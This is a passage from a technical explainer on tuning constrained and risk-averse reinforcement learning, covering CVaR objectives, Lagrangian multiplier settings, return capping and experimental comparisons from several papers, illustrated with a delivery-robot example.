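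An ordinary reward can reproduce these objectives if the state already contains the reward so far. Skalse and Abate mention environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, so the state determines what the agent has collected. Elsewhere the designer can add the running total to the state. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, then replace the reward at step t with

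min(Rₜ, K) − min(Rₜ₋₁, K),

where Rₜ is the total after step t and K is a cap. Over an episode these rewards add up to the return or the cap, whichever is lower. The paper proves that if K is the α-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy, maximising the expected capped return also maximises CVaR.

In the coin example, K is 50. After a flip that gives 40 points, a success under B earns only 10 of its 12 points before reaching the cap, while a crash still loses 20. B's mean is therefore 8.5, below A's 10. After a flip that gives 0, neither policy reaches the cap, so B's mean is still higher, at 10.4 to A's 10. An ordinary algorithm trained on the capped reward would find the best plan, but nobody knows the right cap beforehand, so the algorithm has to estimate it during training.

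Muni and colleagues arrived at a reward that is the same as this one when there is no discounting. It is also a case of potential-based shaping, in which the potential Φ = −max(0, b) spreads the final reward for Bäuerle and Ott's agent over the whole episode. The change matters most in problems that never end, because they have no last step at which to give that reward. Muni and colleagues proved that in these problems, the only bounded solution to the older equations assigns zero to every state, which gives the agent no guidance. With their reward, the only bounded solution is the correct one.

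### Limits on the tail of the cost

The delivery robot that crossed four wet tiles in one episode out of four met its limit on the average cost, but a limit on the CVaR of the cost excludes that behaviour. At α = 0.25, the CVaR is the average number of wet tiles crossed in the quarter of episodes with the highest cost. It is 4 for this robot and 1 for a robot that always takes the detour. With a CVaR limit of 1, the best policy is the detour, even when it takes 18 moves.

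The difference is starker for rare disasters. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise has the same expected cost as one that incurs a cost of 1 every time, so a limit of 1 on the expected cost allows both. At α = 0.05 the first policy's CVaR is 20 and the second's is 1, so the same limit on the CVaR allows only the second. Lowering the limit on the expected cost to 0.05 would exclude the first policy, but it would also exclude the second, whose routine cost is harmless.

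A CVaR limit also means that the cost exceeds the limit in at most a fraction α of episodes, because the average of the worst episodes cannot be lower than the least costly of them. But it still allows rare disasters. With α = 0.05 and a limit of 1, a policy could incur a cost of 100 in one episode out of 2,000, whereas the same limit on expected cost would allow this in one out of 100.

Training can combine the CVaR formula with the Lagrangian method. For a cost C and a limit d, the objective becomes

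J(π) − λ(y + (1/α) E[max(0, C − y)] − d),

where y is now a threshold on the cost. After each batch, the algorithm sets y to the cost that only a fraction α of episodes exceed, then updates λ and the policy as usual, with the CVaR in place of the average cost. The policy pays only for the part of an episode's cost above y, at a rate of λ/α.

The constraint can apply to the return instead of a separate cost. Tamar and colleagues point out that some fields use CVaR mainly as a constraint of this kind, and that their gradient estimate is the main component needed to enforce it with standard penalty methods. For A and B, maximising the mean while keeping the CVaR at α = 0.1 above −5 selects B, whose CVaR is −4. B alone does not meet a floor of 0, but the agent can choose between A and B at random at the start of each episode. The best mixture that meets this floor picks B two times out of three,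 for a mean of 10.27. If the floor is 10, only A meets it.

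## Why are Lagrangian methods hard to tune?

With a Lagrangian method, the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty weight, but still has to choose the cost, its limit, and the numbers that control how the weight is adjusted. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, lists four settings for the multiplier: the cost limit, the starting value of λ, its step size, and the optimiser that turns the measured violation into a step. It warns that different tasks need different settings. The table gives the usual symptoms of a bad choice.

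| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | The agent gives up too much reward, or no policy can meet the limit | The limit has no effect |
| Starting λ | The agent breaks the limit for a long time | The agent avoids the cost and hardly learns the task |
| Multiplier step size or gains | λ lags behind the cost, which overshoots | λ jumps about and the return falls |
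| Cap on λ | The penalty never becomes heavy enough | An impossible limit drowns out the reward |
| Scale of the reward relative to the cost | Each unit of λ weighs too much | Each unit of λ weighs too little |
| Discount factor of the cost critic | The agent ignores costs that come later | Predicted costs become noisy |

The cost function can be misspecified in the same ways as a reward. If the delivery robot incurs a cost only when it enters a wet tile, it can wait there at no further cost. If it incurs a cost for every second on a wet tile, it has a reason to cross quickly, which makes slipping more likely. OmniSafe also lists tasks with several costs among the difficult cases. Adding the costs leaves only one multiplier to tune, but if wet tiles and collisions share a limit of 1, the robot may meet it by avoiding wet tiles and hitting one trolley per delivery.

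### Where λ starts and how fast it moves

*CSPO* tested a Lagrangian version of PPO with several starting values of λ. High values often produced overly cautious policies, and low ones led to long constraint violations or swings in the cost. Researchers have no common default starting value. Stooke and colleagues used 0, while *RECREG* (2026), a paper on a safety filter, lists 10 and 100 for its Lagrangian method, with a step size of 0.01.

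Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of one wet tile and λ starts at 100 with that step size. The robot stands still, so its cost is 1 below the limit and each update lowers λ by 0.01. The detour only becomes worthwhile when λ drops below 3, which takes 9,700 updates, or 700 if λ starts at 10. If λ starts at 0, the robot drives through four wet tiles, λ rises by 0.03 per update, and the detour becomes the better route after 34 updates.

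A larger step size would shorten the wait, but a multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy too conservative, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. A bound from Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, makes the trade-off precise. After K updates with step size η, the best multiplier so far gives a value within

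(λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηK) + ηG²/2 + the average policy error

of the value at the ideal multiplier λ*. Here λ₀ is the starting value, G is the most by which the cost could miss its limit, and the policy error is how far each policy falls short of the best one for its λ. A small η makes the first term large, and a large η makes the second term large. The sum is smallest at η = |λ₀ − λ*|/(G√K), so the best step size depends on how far λ starts from a value the designer doesn't know. This is only a worst-case bound, but it suggests that the starting value and the step size need tuning together.

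A PID controller replaces η with three gains. *LOCU* (2026), which handles several constraints at once, tried different sets of gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues and found that choosing them is still a practical bottleneck. Gains also don't carry over between versions of the controller. Stooke and colleagues calculate λ afresh at every update, whereas *LOCU* adds all three terms to the previous λ. Its proportional term therefore accumulates, as only the integral term does in Stooke and colleagues' version, so the same gain has a different effect.

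### Units and the cost critic

If the hospital multiplies all the robot's rewards by ten, the best route under a limit of one wet tile stays the same, but the range of penalties that produce it changes from 1–3 to 10–30. Stooke and colleagues point out that the starting λ and every gain would also have to be ten times larger for training to go the same way. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a single run as the agent improves.

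Their remedy is to rescale the cost gradient at each update so that it is as long as the reward gradient. With g for the reward gradient and b for the cost gradient, the policy moves in the direction

g − λ(|g|/|b|)b.

When training settles at the limit, the two parts cancel, so they must have the same length. In principle, this makes the best λ 1 in every task. A test on a navigation task used rewards at a tenth of their normal size, at normal size and at ten times normal size. Without the rescaling, training went very differently in the three cases, and at the largest scale λ had not reached its final value by the end. With the rescaling, the three runs were nearly identical.

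The cost critic has its own learning rate and discount factor. *RECREG* lists cost discounts of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.9, a wet tile 20 moves ahead counts for 0.12 of a tile, compared with 0.82 at 0.99. Stooke and colleagues update λ from the undiscounted cost of the whole episode. If the delivery robot combined that update with a critic that discounts by 0.9, the water would raise λ, but the critic would give the water little weight when the robot chose its route at the loading bay. The robot might react only once it was close to the wet tiles, where it has no good alternative.

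### How much the best weight varies

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared multiplier updates with the best fixed λ they could find. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a point-like robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have to run as fast as possible within a speed limit.

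For each task, the team trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per value, and recorded the average return and cost over the last 5% of training. They then trained agents with three kinds of multiplier (the best fixed λ, the plain update and a PID controller) at two cost limits. The 2,480 training runs took about 57,000 core-hours, or 23 each.

Plotting return against cost for the fixed weights gives an estimate of the Pareto frontier, the set of policies whose return cannot rise unless their cost rises too. The frontier's slope is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. For the delivery robot, the frontier is a straight line with slope 3 from standing still (no wet tiles, return 0) to the detour (one tile, return 3), then a line with slope 1 to the short route (four tiles, return 6). In theory the best multiplier equals the slope at the cost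 limit, so it is 3 for a limit below one tile and 1 for a limit between one and four.

The estimated frontiers have different shapes. On PointCircle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so tightening the limit from 100 to 50 loses little return, but tightening it from 20 to 10 loses a lot. On PointButton, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again after that.

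The next table shows the best fixed λ for each limit. It also shows which of the three kinds of multiplier had the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit. The tight and loose limits were 10 and 25 for the first four tasks, and 25 and 400 for the others.

| Task | Best λ, tight limit | Best λ, loose limit | Winner, tight limit | Winner, loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
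| PointCircle | 1.07 | 0.80 | fixed | PID |
| PointGoal | 4.67 | 2.31 | plain | none |
| PointButton | 7.95 | 4.33 | plain | PID |
| PointPush | 2.24 | 0.73 | plain | PID |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 | plain | PID |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 | plain | plain |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 | PID | fixed |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 | PID | plain |

The best λ ranges from 0.07 to 7.95, although all the runs used the rescaling that should make it 1. It may differ from 1 because gradient estimates are noisy and training stops before the gradients cancel exactly. The lowest value is less certain than the others because it lies outside the tested range.

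The plain update won seven of the 16 comparisons, the PID controller six and the fixed weight two. None won the remaining one, PointGoal with the loose limit, because all three exceeded the limit. Some of the wins could be luck. On PointCircle with the tight limit, for example, the fixed weight's return was 43.42 and the plain update's was 42.43, with standard deviations of 3.35 and 5.25 across seeds. The sizes of the violations are more informative. The plain update exceeded the limit in four comparisons, by less than 3 each time. The PID controller exceeded it in seven, and on PointGoal its cost was 27.47 when the limit was 10.

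That failure may be due to low gains. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, while the plain update's step size was 0.035. The best fixed λ on this task was 4.67, and both multipliers started at 1. With 1,750 updates per run, the PID multiplier could reach 4.67 only if the cost exceeded its limit by an average of 21 throughout training. The penalty was therefore probably too light for most of the run.

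### The same weight, different outcomes

The fixed weights were chosen with hindsight, after 250 runs per task, yet the cost still exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons. In other cases it was far below the limit. With a limit of 25, the best fixed λ gave a cost of 4.75 ± 3.93 on PointCircle and 14.11 ± 4.93 on PointButton. Spoor and colleagues attribute the PointButton result to the smoothing of their estimated frontier.

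On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the cost was 283.79 ± 427.59. A cost cannot be negative, so a spread this wide means some runs had a very high cost and many had almost none. Three runs at about 925 and seven at about 10 would give roughly these figures. The average is within the limit, but perhaps no single run came near it. One would expect this at a weight where two very different behaviours earn nearly the same score and the random seed determines which one the agent learns. On Ant with a limit of 25, the fixed weight gave an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697. The plain update gave 3,387 ± 23, but its cost slightly exceeded the limit.

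These fixed weights differ from the fixed penalties of reward engineering. The rescaling multiplies λ by a factor that changes during training, so the number of reward points per unit of cost changes even when λ is constant.

Spoor and colleagues also note that nearly all their experiments used PPO. In a preliminary test with SAC on PointCircle, with 15 weights and five seeds, the frontier had a different shape and PPO had the better trade-off. They caution that a steep frontier shows how much return a limit takes away, but doesn't necessarily mean the task is hard to learn.

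### Choosing a limit

Sometimes the requirement sets the limit, as when the cleaners can mop up only one wet tile per delivery, but often it doesn't. In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a product manager who wants to improve one measure of a product without letting another fall by more than "approximately X%". X is often inaccurate and may be impossible to achieve.

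A cost limit has no effect if an unconstrained agent would stay below it, as was the case for some tasks in the CRAX benchmark. The designer usually has to train an unconstrained agent to find out what cost it incurs, as Stooke and colleagues did to check that their limits made a difference.

Even then, the designer doesn't know how much return each unit of cost is worth. An unconstrained delivery robot crosses four wet tiles. Lowering the limit from four to three reduces return by 1 point, while lowering it from one to zero reduces return by 3 points and ends all deliveries. The designer would need to know the frontier to predict these losses, and estimating it took 250 runs per task in the study by Spoor and colleagues.

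They recommend testing algorithms at two or three limits per task, including at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 20 and 150 for PointCircle, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. Many papers use a single limit of 25 for every task, which can make one algorithm look better than another only because of where 25 falls on the frontier.

A designer who needs one reliable policy may also have to train with a stricter limit than the real one. On PointCircle with a limit of 25, the plain update averaged a cost of 19.94, with a standard deviation of 7.73. If the costs are normally distributed, about a quarter of runs end above the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of a stricter training limit but don't test how much stricter it should be.

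### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose the loading bay is wet, so every episode starts with one wet tile and no policy can meet a limit of 0.5. The cost always exceeds the limit by at least 0.5, so with a step size of 0.035, λ rises by at least 0.0175 at every update and passes 17 after 1,000 updates. By then the reward makes up less than 6% of the combined objective, and its share keeps shrinking. The robot learns to stand still, even though that also breaks the limit.

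Calian and colleagues tested how much this matters on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. They included some limits that the agent could meet and some that it could not. They scored each method by its return, which could reach about 1,000, minus 1,000 times the amount by which its cost exceeded the limit. The table gives averages over all tasks and limits, with eight seeds for each combination.

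| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed λ = 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed λ = 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed λ = 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |
| Plain multiplier update | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

Raising the fixed weight from 1 to 100 cut the return by more than half without reducing violations. The plain update did about as well as a fixed weight of 1, but its return collapsed on the cart task with a limit that was impossible to meet.

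MetaL, the team's own method, adjusts the multiplier's step size during training. After each update, it measures the critic's prediction error on data held back from that update. It then calculates whether a slightly larger or smaller step size would have reduced the error, and moves the step size in that direction. A gradient computed through a training update to adjust a setting like this is called a meta-gradient.

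When the agent could meet the limit, the step size rose while violations were large and fell once the cost reached the limit. When the limit was impossible to meet, the step size shrank almost to zero, so λ stopped rising and the agent kept learning the task at a nearly constant weight. The step size stays small because each change to it is proportional to its current value.

MetaL tunes the step size automatically, but the designer then has to choose a second step size for adjusting the first, a starting value, and the error that the adjustment should reduce. Using the policy's loss as that error, instead of the critic's, gave the worst results of the three options tested. The critic's error also doesn't reflect how much reward a violation is worth, so the compromise depends on where λ happens to stop. MetaL scored only 6% higher than a fixed weight of 0.1, and the experiments included no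 weight between 0.1 and 1.

A cap on λ is a simpler protection. Once λ reaches the cap, the method behaves like a fixed penalty, so the designer has to know which penalty would be acceptable. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found caps by testing a range of fixed multipliers on training tasks. Their agent's network doesn't change after training, so the agent adapts to a new task through the record of earlier episodes in its input and through the multiplier, which rises after an episode over budget and falls after one under it. In each of five environments, the cap was the largest tested multiplier up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalized value. They then set the step size equal to the cap, a rule they had chosen in one environment.

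The method therefore needs a search over fixed weights before it can adjust the weight automatically, and the 75% figure is a further choice about how much reward to give up. The adaptive multiplier lowered the share of episodes over budget in all five environments compared with no multiplier, but in Ant it raised the average amount by which episodes exceeded the budget from 1.56 to 2.23.

### Learning the limit or changing the policy's steps

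*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) learns both the cost limit and SAC's temperature, which controls how randomly the agent acts. A slightly higher limit lowers the multiplier, which changes the next policy, so the algorithm can calculate how the limit affects performance. It then moves the limit in the direction that makes a weighted combination of reward and cost worse. The paper's rationale is that the limit should reflect the policy's worst case, which it presents as an intuition rather than a proven rule.

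On five simulated robot tasks, the method performed better than or comparably to other Lagrangian methods. With little tuning beforehand, a real robot arm also learned to pour coffee from a mug into a cup without spilling it. The designer no longer has to fix the limit, but has to choose its starting value and learning rate, along with learning rates for the temperature, the multiplier and the policy.

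Whether an algorithm should change the limit depends on what the limit means. In Meta SAC-Lag, the limit applies to a discounted estimate of the probability of failure. No value for this limit is obviously correct, so learning it makes some sense. If the limit were the greatest force a care robot may apply to a patient's arm, the algorithm would be changing the requirement to suit the policy.

Chen and colleagues leave both the limit and the multiplier's step size alone, and adjust the policy's learning rate. A car in one of their simulations learned best with a rate of 0.0006 when λ was fixed at 1, and with 0.0003 when λ was fixed at 5. They therefore make the rate fall as λ rises. From two versions of the bound on the policy error, they derive the rates

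1/(2L) and μ/(2L²), where L = L_R + λL_C.

L_R and L_C measure how quickly the gradients of return and cost can change, and μ is the minimum curvature of the combined objective. If L_R and L_C are equal, raising λ from 1 to 5 divides the first rate by three and the second by nine. The first rule closely resembles dividing the policy's objective by 1 + λ, which Stooke and colleagues had already done.

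On four simulated tasks, with the algorithms PPO and DDPG, the adaptive rates matched or beat constant ones and made training more stable. The new parameters are the constants in the formulas, whose values are unknown for a neural network, so the designer has to choose substitutes. The reported results were not very sensitive to this choice. However, the theory assumes that the combined objective has a single optimum for each λ, which is generally not true of neural network policies.

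*CSPO* relies less on the multiplier by adding a correction to the policy update that moves the policy back toward the constraint limit. The algorithm recovered from bad starting values more reliably than PPO with a plain multiplier, and its cost fluctuated less when the multiplier's step size changed. The correction introduces a coefficient that sets its strength, and the paper also tests a rule that adapts this coefficient to the size of the violation. The paper claims only greater robustness to the multiplier's settings.

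## Why are risk-sensitive methods hard to tune?

A CVaR objective has only the risk level α to adjust, with no multiplier, but a small α leaves the algorithm very little data. At α = 0.05, the basic CVaR gradient uses only the worst five episodes in a batch of 100, and the best of those five gets zero weight because it sets the threshold. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/α, which is 20 here. Limits on the tail of a cost have the same problem. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size of a CVaR constraint as αN for a batch of N episodes.

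### Blindness to success

The basic method discards episodes with high returns, whether those returns came from luck or from the agent choosing good actions. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

In the Guarded Maze, for example, reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses the agent 1 point, up to a total of 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route has the highest mean return, but a longer route around the guard has the highest CVaR at α = 0.05.

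With the basic method, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard, so they all returned −32. In a batch of 100, the threshold is then −32 and those 90 episodes get a weight of −32 − (−32) = 0. The algorithm discards the other ten, even if one of them took the long route perfectly, so the gradient is zero and the policy stops changing.

Waiting for a lucky batch rarely helps. Suppose the worst fraction b of returns are identical, and b is larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

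n · exp(−2N(b − α)²).

For b = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, this probability is less than one in ten million over a million updates. They also found similar limitations in methods whose critics learn the whole distribution of returns.

Excessive caution can produce the same flat tail. Mead and colleagues tested a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. At α = 0.2, the basic method learned to bet nothing, although better policies exist. Once the agent stops betting, every episode returns zero, so the gradient vanishes and the agent gathers no new betting experience that could restore it.

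In the 2022 experiments by Greenberg and colleagues, the basic method also stayed too far behind the car ahead in a driving task and paid for more servers than necessary in a task about handling user requests. An ordinary policy gradient, by contrast, had an accident in the driving task and could not handle a peak in requests in the other.

### Starting without risk aversion

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts training at a risk level of 1 and gradually lowers it to the target, so early on the agent learns from every episode, including the successful ones. CeSoR also samples harsh conditions more often, such as mazes with a guard present, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. If the sampler could draw episodes directly from the worst fraction α, the gradient's variance would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, which would cancel the loss of sample efficiency.

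CeSoR had a higher mean and CVaR than the basic method on all three benchmarks. But it adds settings for the speed of the schedule and the share of each batch drawn from normal conditions, as well as a quantile that guides the sampler. The designer also has to be able to control the conditions, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible elsewhere.

Mead and colleagues point out that scheduling the risk level can leave the agent stuck in the best risk-neutral policy if the cautious policy is very different. In the maze, an agent that starts with a risk level of 1 first learns the short route. Lowering the level later makes that route look bad, but by then the agent may never try the long one.

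The original maze made this switch easier. Its deductions stopped at 32 points, so wandering until time ran out returned −32, while Mead and colleagues list a CVaR of −54 for the short route. The agent therefore had a reason to leave the short route before it had found the long one. When they removed the limit, the agent could lose 161 points by wandering, so the short route was worse than the long route but better than wandering. They did not test CeSoR on this harder version.

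### Capping returns

Mead and colleagues' Return Capping, from April 2025, keeps every episode but counts its return only up to a cap K, ideally the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's return. To estimate that quantile, the algorithm moves the cap after each batch toward the batch's own α-quantile v:

K ← max(K_min, K + η(v − K)).

Here η is the step size of the cap. The minimum K_min prevents the tail from becoming flat again. Without it, if 90% of episodes returned −32, the cap would settle at −32 and a successful episode would also count as −32.

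The minimum must not exceed the right cap. Any policy's CVaR meets this condition, because it is at most the best policy's CVaR, which is at most the best policy's α-quantile. Mead and colleagues suggest a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, on the assumption that a task worth solving has a policy that does slightly better. If a task has no do-nothing policy, they use a random policy instead. The table shows the minimums they tried.

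| Task | α | η | From doing nothing or acting at random | From the risk-neutral policy's CVaR | From the best CVaR policy's quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −16 | 16 |
| Driving | 0.05 | 0.6 | −256 | 6 | 27 |
| Maze, continuous | 0.05 | 0.2 | −151 | −54 | −3.7 |
| Maze, grid | 0.2 | 0.2 | −90 | −40 | −4 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | 0.8 | −128 | 200 | 270 |

In the continuous maze, Return Capping found the safe route with all six seeds, while the basic method never reached the goal. A version of PPO trained on only the worst episodes found the safe route with two seeds, took the short route with one and did not reach the goal with three. In the driving task, this version of PPO did about as well as Return Capping on six of eight seeds but did not reach the goal on the other two.

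The best minimum differed between tasks. In the betting game, the high minimum in the last column worked best. In the mazes, such a high minimum led the agent to the short route, because that route earned more from the start. A low minimum made both routes count the same at first, so the agent had time to discover the long one. In Lunar Lander, the low minimum did not reliably lead to the best policy, so the team used a minimum of 200. To find that number, they first had to train a risk-neutral policy for 400,000 steps.

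### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this fact to add a second gradient, which comes from a distributional critic trained on all episodes. The policy then moves in the direction

(1 − ω) × CVaR gradient + ω × quantile gradient.

The new parameter is the trade-off weight ω. Luo and Delage kept it at 0.5 throughout training in a maze. In Lunar Lander, they kept it at 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then reduced it steadily to zero. In a pendulum task, they switched it from 0.5 to zero after 25% of training. Once ω reaches zero, the algorithm is the basic CVaR method again and has the same convergence properties. Whether the quantile updates find the best policy from any starting point is an open question.

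The tests used ten seeds and 20 episodes per update, so at α = 0.1 the basic method learned from just two of those episodes. It failed in the maze. The new method quickly settled on the safe route, while Return Capping found that route with only some seeds. In Lunar Lander, landing on the right side added a random reward with a mean of zero, so a cautious agent should land on the left. Only the new method did so almost every time. But Luo and Delage tested a slightly modified version of Return Capping, with a cap chosen in advance (in two tasks, from a list of four values) and without PPO's limit on policy changes.

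Jeong and Hong (2026), a rival team, later compared both remedies in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*. They trained agents to choose one of ten dates on which to exercise a financial option, with α = 0.2 and ten seeds per setting. Across the 12 settings in which all the assets were equally volatile, 13 of the basic method's 120 runs collapsed, with the agent exercising the option almost immediately. In one setting, the basic method's average CVaR was 47.9 with a standard deviation of 23.9, about what eight good runs near 59.8 and two runs at zero would give.

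No runs collapsed with either quantile gradients or Return Capping. Quantile gradients had a slightly higher average CVaR in all 12 settings but took about twice as long to train. However, Jeong and Hong calculated Return Capping's minimum from the results of their own method, DIOS, and did not count the time this took.

DIOS starts with a risk level of 1 for a warm-up period and then lowers it linearly, and the designer sets the length of both phases. It had the highest average CVaR in all 24 settings tested, though its lead over quantile gradients was sometimes negligible (89.378 against 89.375). It can also learn from payoffs on dates the agent did not choose, because exercising an option does not change asset prices, whereas a robot's actions affect what happens next.

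### How the need for data grows

Deng and colleagues worked out how many samples an agent needs when it applies CVaR at every step. They assume S states, A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and episodes that never end, with a discount factor γ. The agent also has a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action on request, so it does not have to explore. To come within ε of the best value in every state, their algorithm needs at most about

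SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ τ² ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is their symbol for the risk level α. Halving the risk level therefore quadruples this bound.

The amount of data actually needed may rise more slowly as τ shrinks. The paper's lower bound, which applies to every algorithm on the hardest problems of this kind, grows only as about 1/τ when τ is small. For the CVaR of the whole return, the paper cites earlier work in which data requirements also grow as 1/τ. The extra data requirement disappears when τ is at least γ, but with a typical γ of 0.99, an agent with such a high τ has almost no risk aversion.

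At the other extreme, τ can be smaller than the probability of the rarest possible transition. CVaR then depends only on the worst next state, and the number of samples needed depends on how long that state takes to appear. If the rarest transition happens once in 1,000 tries, the agent needs on the order of 1,000 samples for each state-action pair, times a logarithmic factor. None of these bounds covers neural network policies, but they show that the weakness of the basic gradient is only part of why risk-averse learning needs more samples.

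### β depends on the units, but α is still a guess

The entropic measure uses all the episodes, but its parameter β, like a penalty weight, has to be retuned when the reward scale changes. At β = 0.01, the agent prefers policy B, which returns 12 in 95% of episodes but crashes and returns −20 in the other 5%, to policy A, which always returns 10. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves β alone, B's value in the original units drops from 10.13 to 4.22, and the agent switches to A.

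The right β also depends on the gamble. If B crashed in 1% of episodes instead of 5%, the agent would switch to A at a β of about 0.097 instead of 0.014. A designer who had raised β until the agent behaved well would have to tune it again.

CVaR gives the same choice between A and B in any units, because multiplying all the returns by ten doesn't change which episodes are the worst 5%. But the remedies partly depend on the units. The minimum cap is set in reward points, so it has to change with the units. In two of their three tasks, Luo and Delage rescaled the quantile gradient to a standard size but not the CVaR gradient, so changing the units would also shift the balance that ω sets.

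Nothing in the task determines α either. If B crashed in 1% of episodes instead of 5%, the α below which the agent prefers A would fall from 0.8 to 0.16, so at α = 0.5 the agent would choose B instead of A. That may be reasonable, since a rarer crash makes B a better gamble, but the designer still has to decide how rare crashes must be for B to be acceptable. Researchers have used 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in versions of the Guarded Maze, and the long route is the right answer each time because they designed the maze that way. The need for data also pushes α upward, however cautious the designer wants the agent to be, because at α = 0.001 only one episode in a batch of 1,000 falls in the tail.

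### Checking whether a setting worked

If the trained agent does nothing, the designer cannot easily tell whether inaction is the best policy at the chosen α or blindness to success has stalled training. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by building tasks in which cautious behaviour is easy to recognize, such as landing on the left. Luo and Delage left out two simulated robots used in earlier work because policies could earn high returns by wandering near the starting point, which made it unclear what cautious behaviour would look like. They consider designing suitable test tasks a research problem.

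A designer who does only a few training runs may also miss a failure. If 11% of runs collapse, as with the basic method on the option task, there is about a 70% chance that none of three runs will collapse.

Measuring the tail of a finished policy's returns is also hard. Policy B has a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.05, and in 100 test episodes the estimate is the average of the five worst returns. B has a 44% chance of crashing fewer than five times, which makes the estimate too high. With three crashes, the estimate is −7.2. It can never be too low, because no episode returns less than −20.

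Rarer disasters take more testing to detect. If a disaster happens in 1 episode out of 1,000, a test of 100 episodes misses it 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 episodes without a disaster. The designer also has to repeat the test for every value of α, β or the cap that might be acceptable.

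## Does constrained training take less work than fitting a reward?

Constrained training probably takes less work than fitting a reward when a task has several requirements, but not when it has only one. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers rarely record how many training runs and how much design work each approach takes.

### 343 trainings and no usable policy

Roy and colleagues ran the largest search over fixed penalties, in a project at the video game company Ubisoft. Their agent has to reach a green tile in a small game world called Arena. It should also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The agent receives a penalty for every step on which it breaks a requirement. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for each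 combination of weights for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Trainings | Policies that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many of those with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the tile, so agents met that requirement at every weight. Lava interferes much more. The two pairs of weights that worked were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. Most of the other 47 training runs produced agents that either broke a requirement or did badly at the task.

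The search doesn't rule out good weights for all three requirements. Seven values per weight make a coarse grid, and a good combination could fall between its points. The team trained only one agent per combination, so good weights could have performed badly because of an unlucky seed. Training for 3 million steps per agent may also have been too short, since the team later trained a constrained agent with five requirements for 10 million. Even so, the search used more than a billion steps in total, about 100 times as many as that constrained run.

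### What the constrained agent needed

The constrained agent used SAC with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each requirement. The team added two requirements to the original three: the agent should be on the ground at least 60% of the time and below a speed limit 99% of the time. With any one of the five requirements, the agent learned the task within 3 million steps. With all five, it met the requirements but never learned to reach the goal. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without violating a requirement.

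The version that worked combined indicator costs, normalised multipliers and a success constraint. The failed agent seems to have had the first two already, so the success constraint probably explains why the later version worked.

An indicator cost is 1 on a step where the agent shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of steps with that behaviour, so the designer can write the limit as a rate, such as 1% of steps in lava, without first training an unconstrained agent to find a sensible limit. The designer can also require the opposite behaviour just by swapping the ones and zeros. Flipping the sign of a penalty to make a bonus can also change how long episodes last, because penalties encourage an agent to end the episode early and bonuses encourage it to prolong the episode.

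But rates can be gamed too. If the delivery robot crosses four wet tiles in eight moves, it spends half its steps on wet floor. If it first waits in a dry corner for 392 steps, the rate drops to 1%, but it crosses just as many wet tiles, so the designer still has to check that the rate measures what matters.

Normalised multipliers always add up to 1 together with the weight on the main reward. For each requirement k, the algorithm adjusts a number zₖ and computes

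λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

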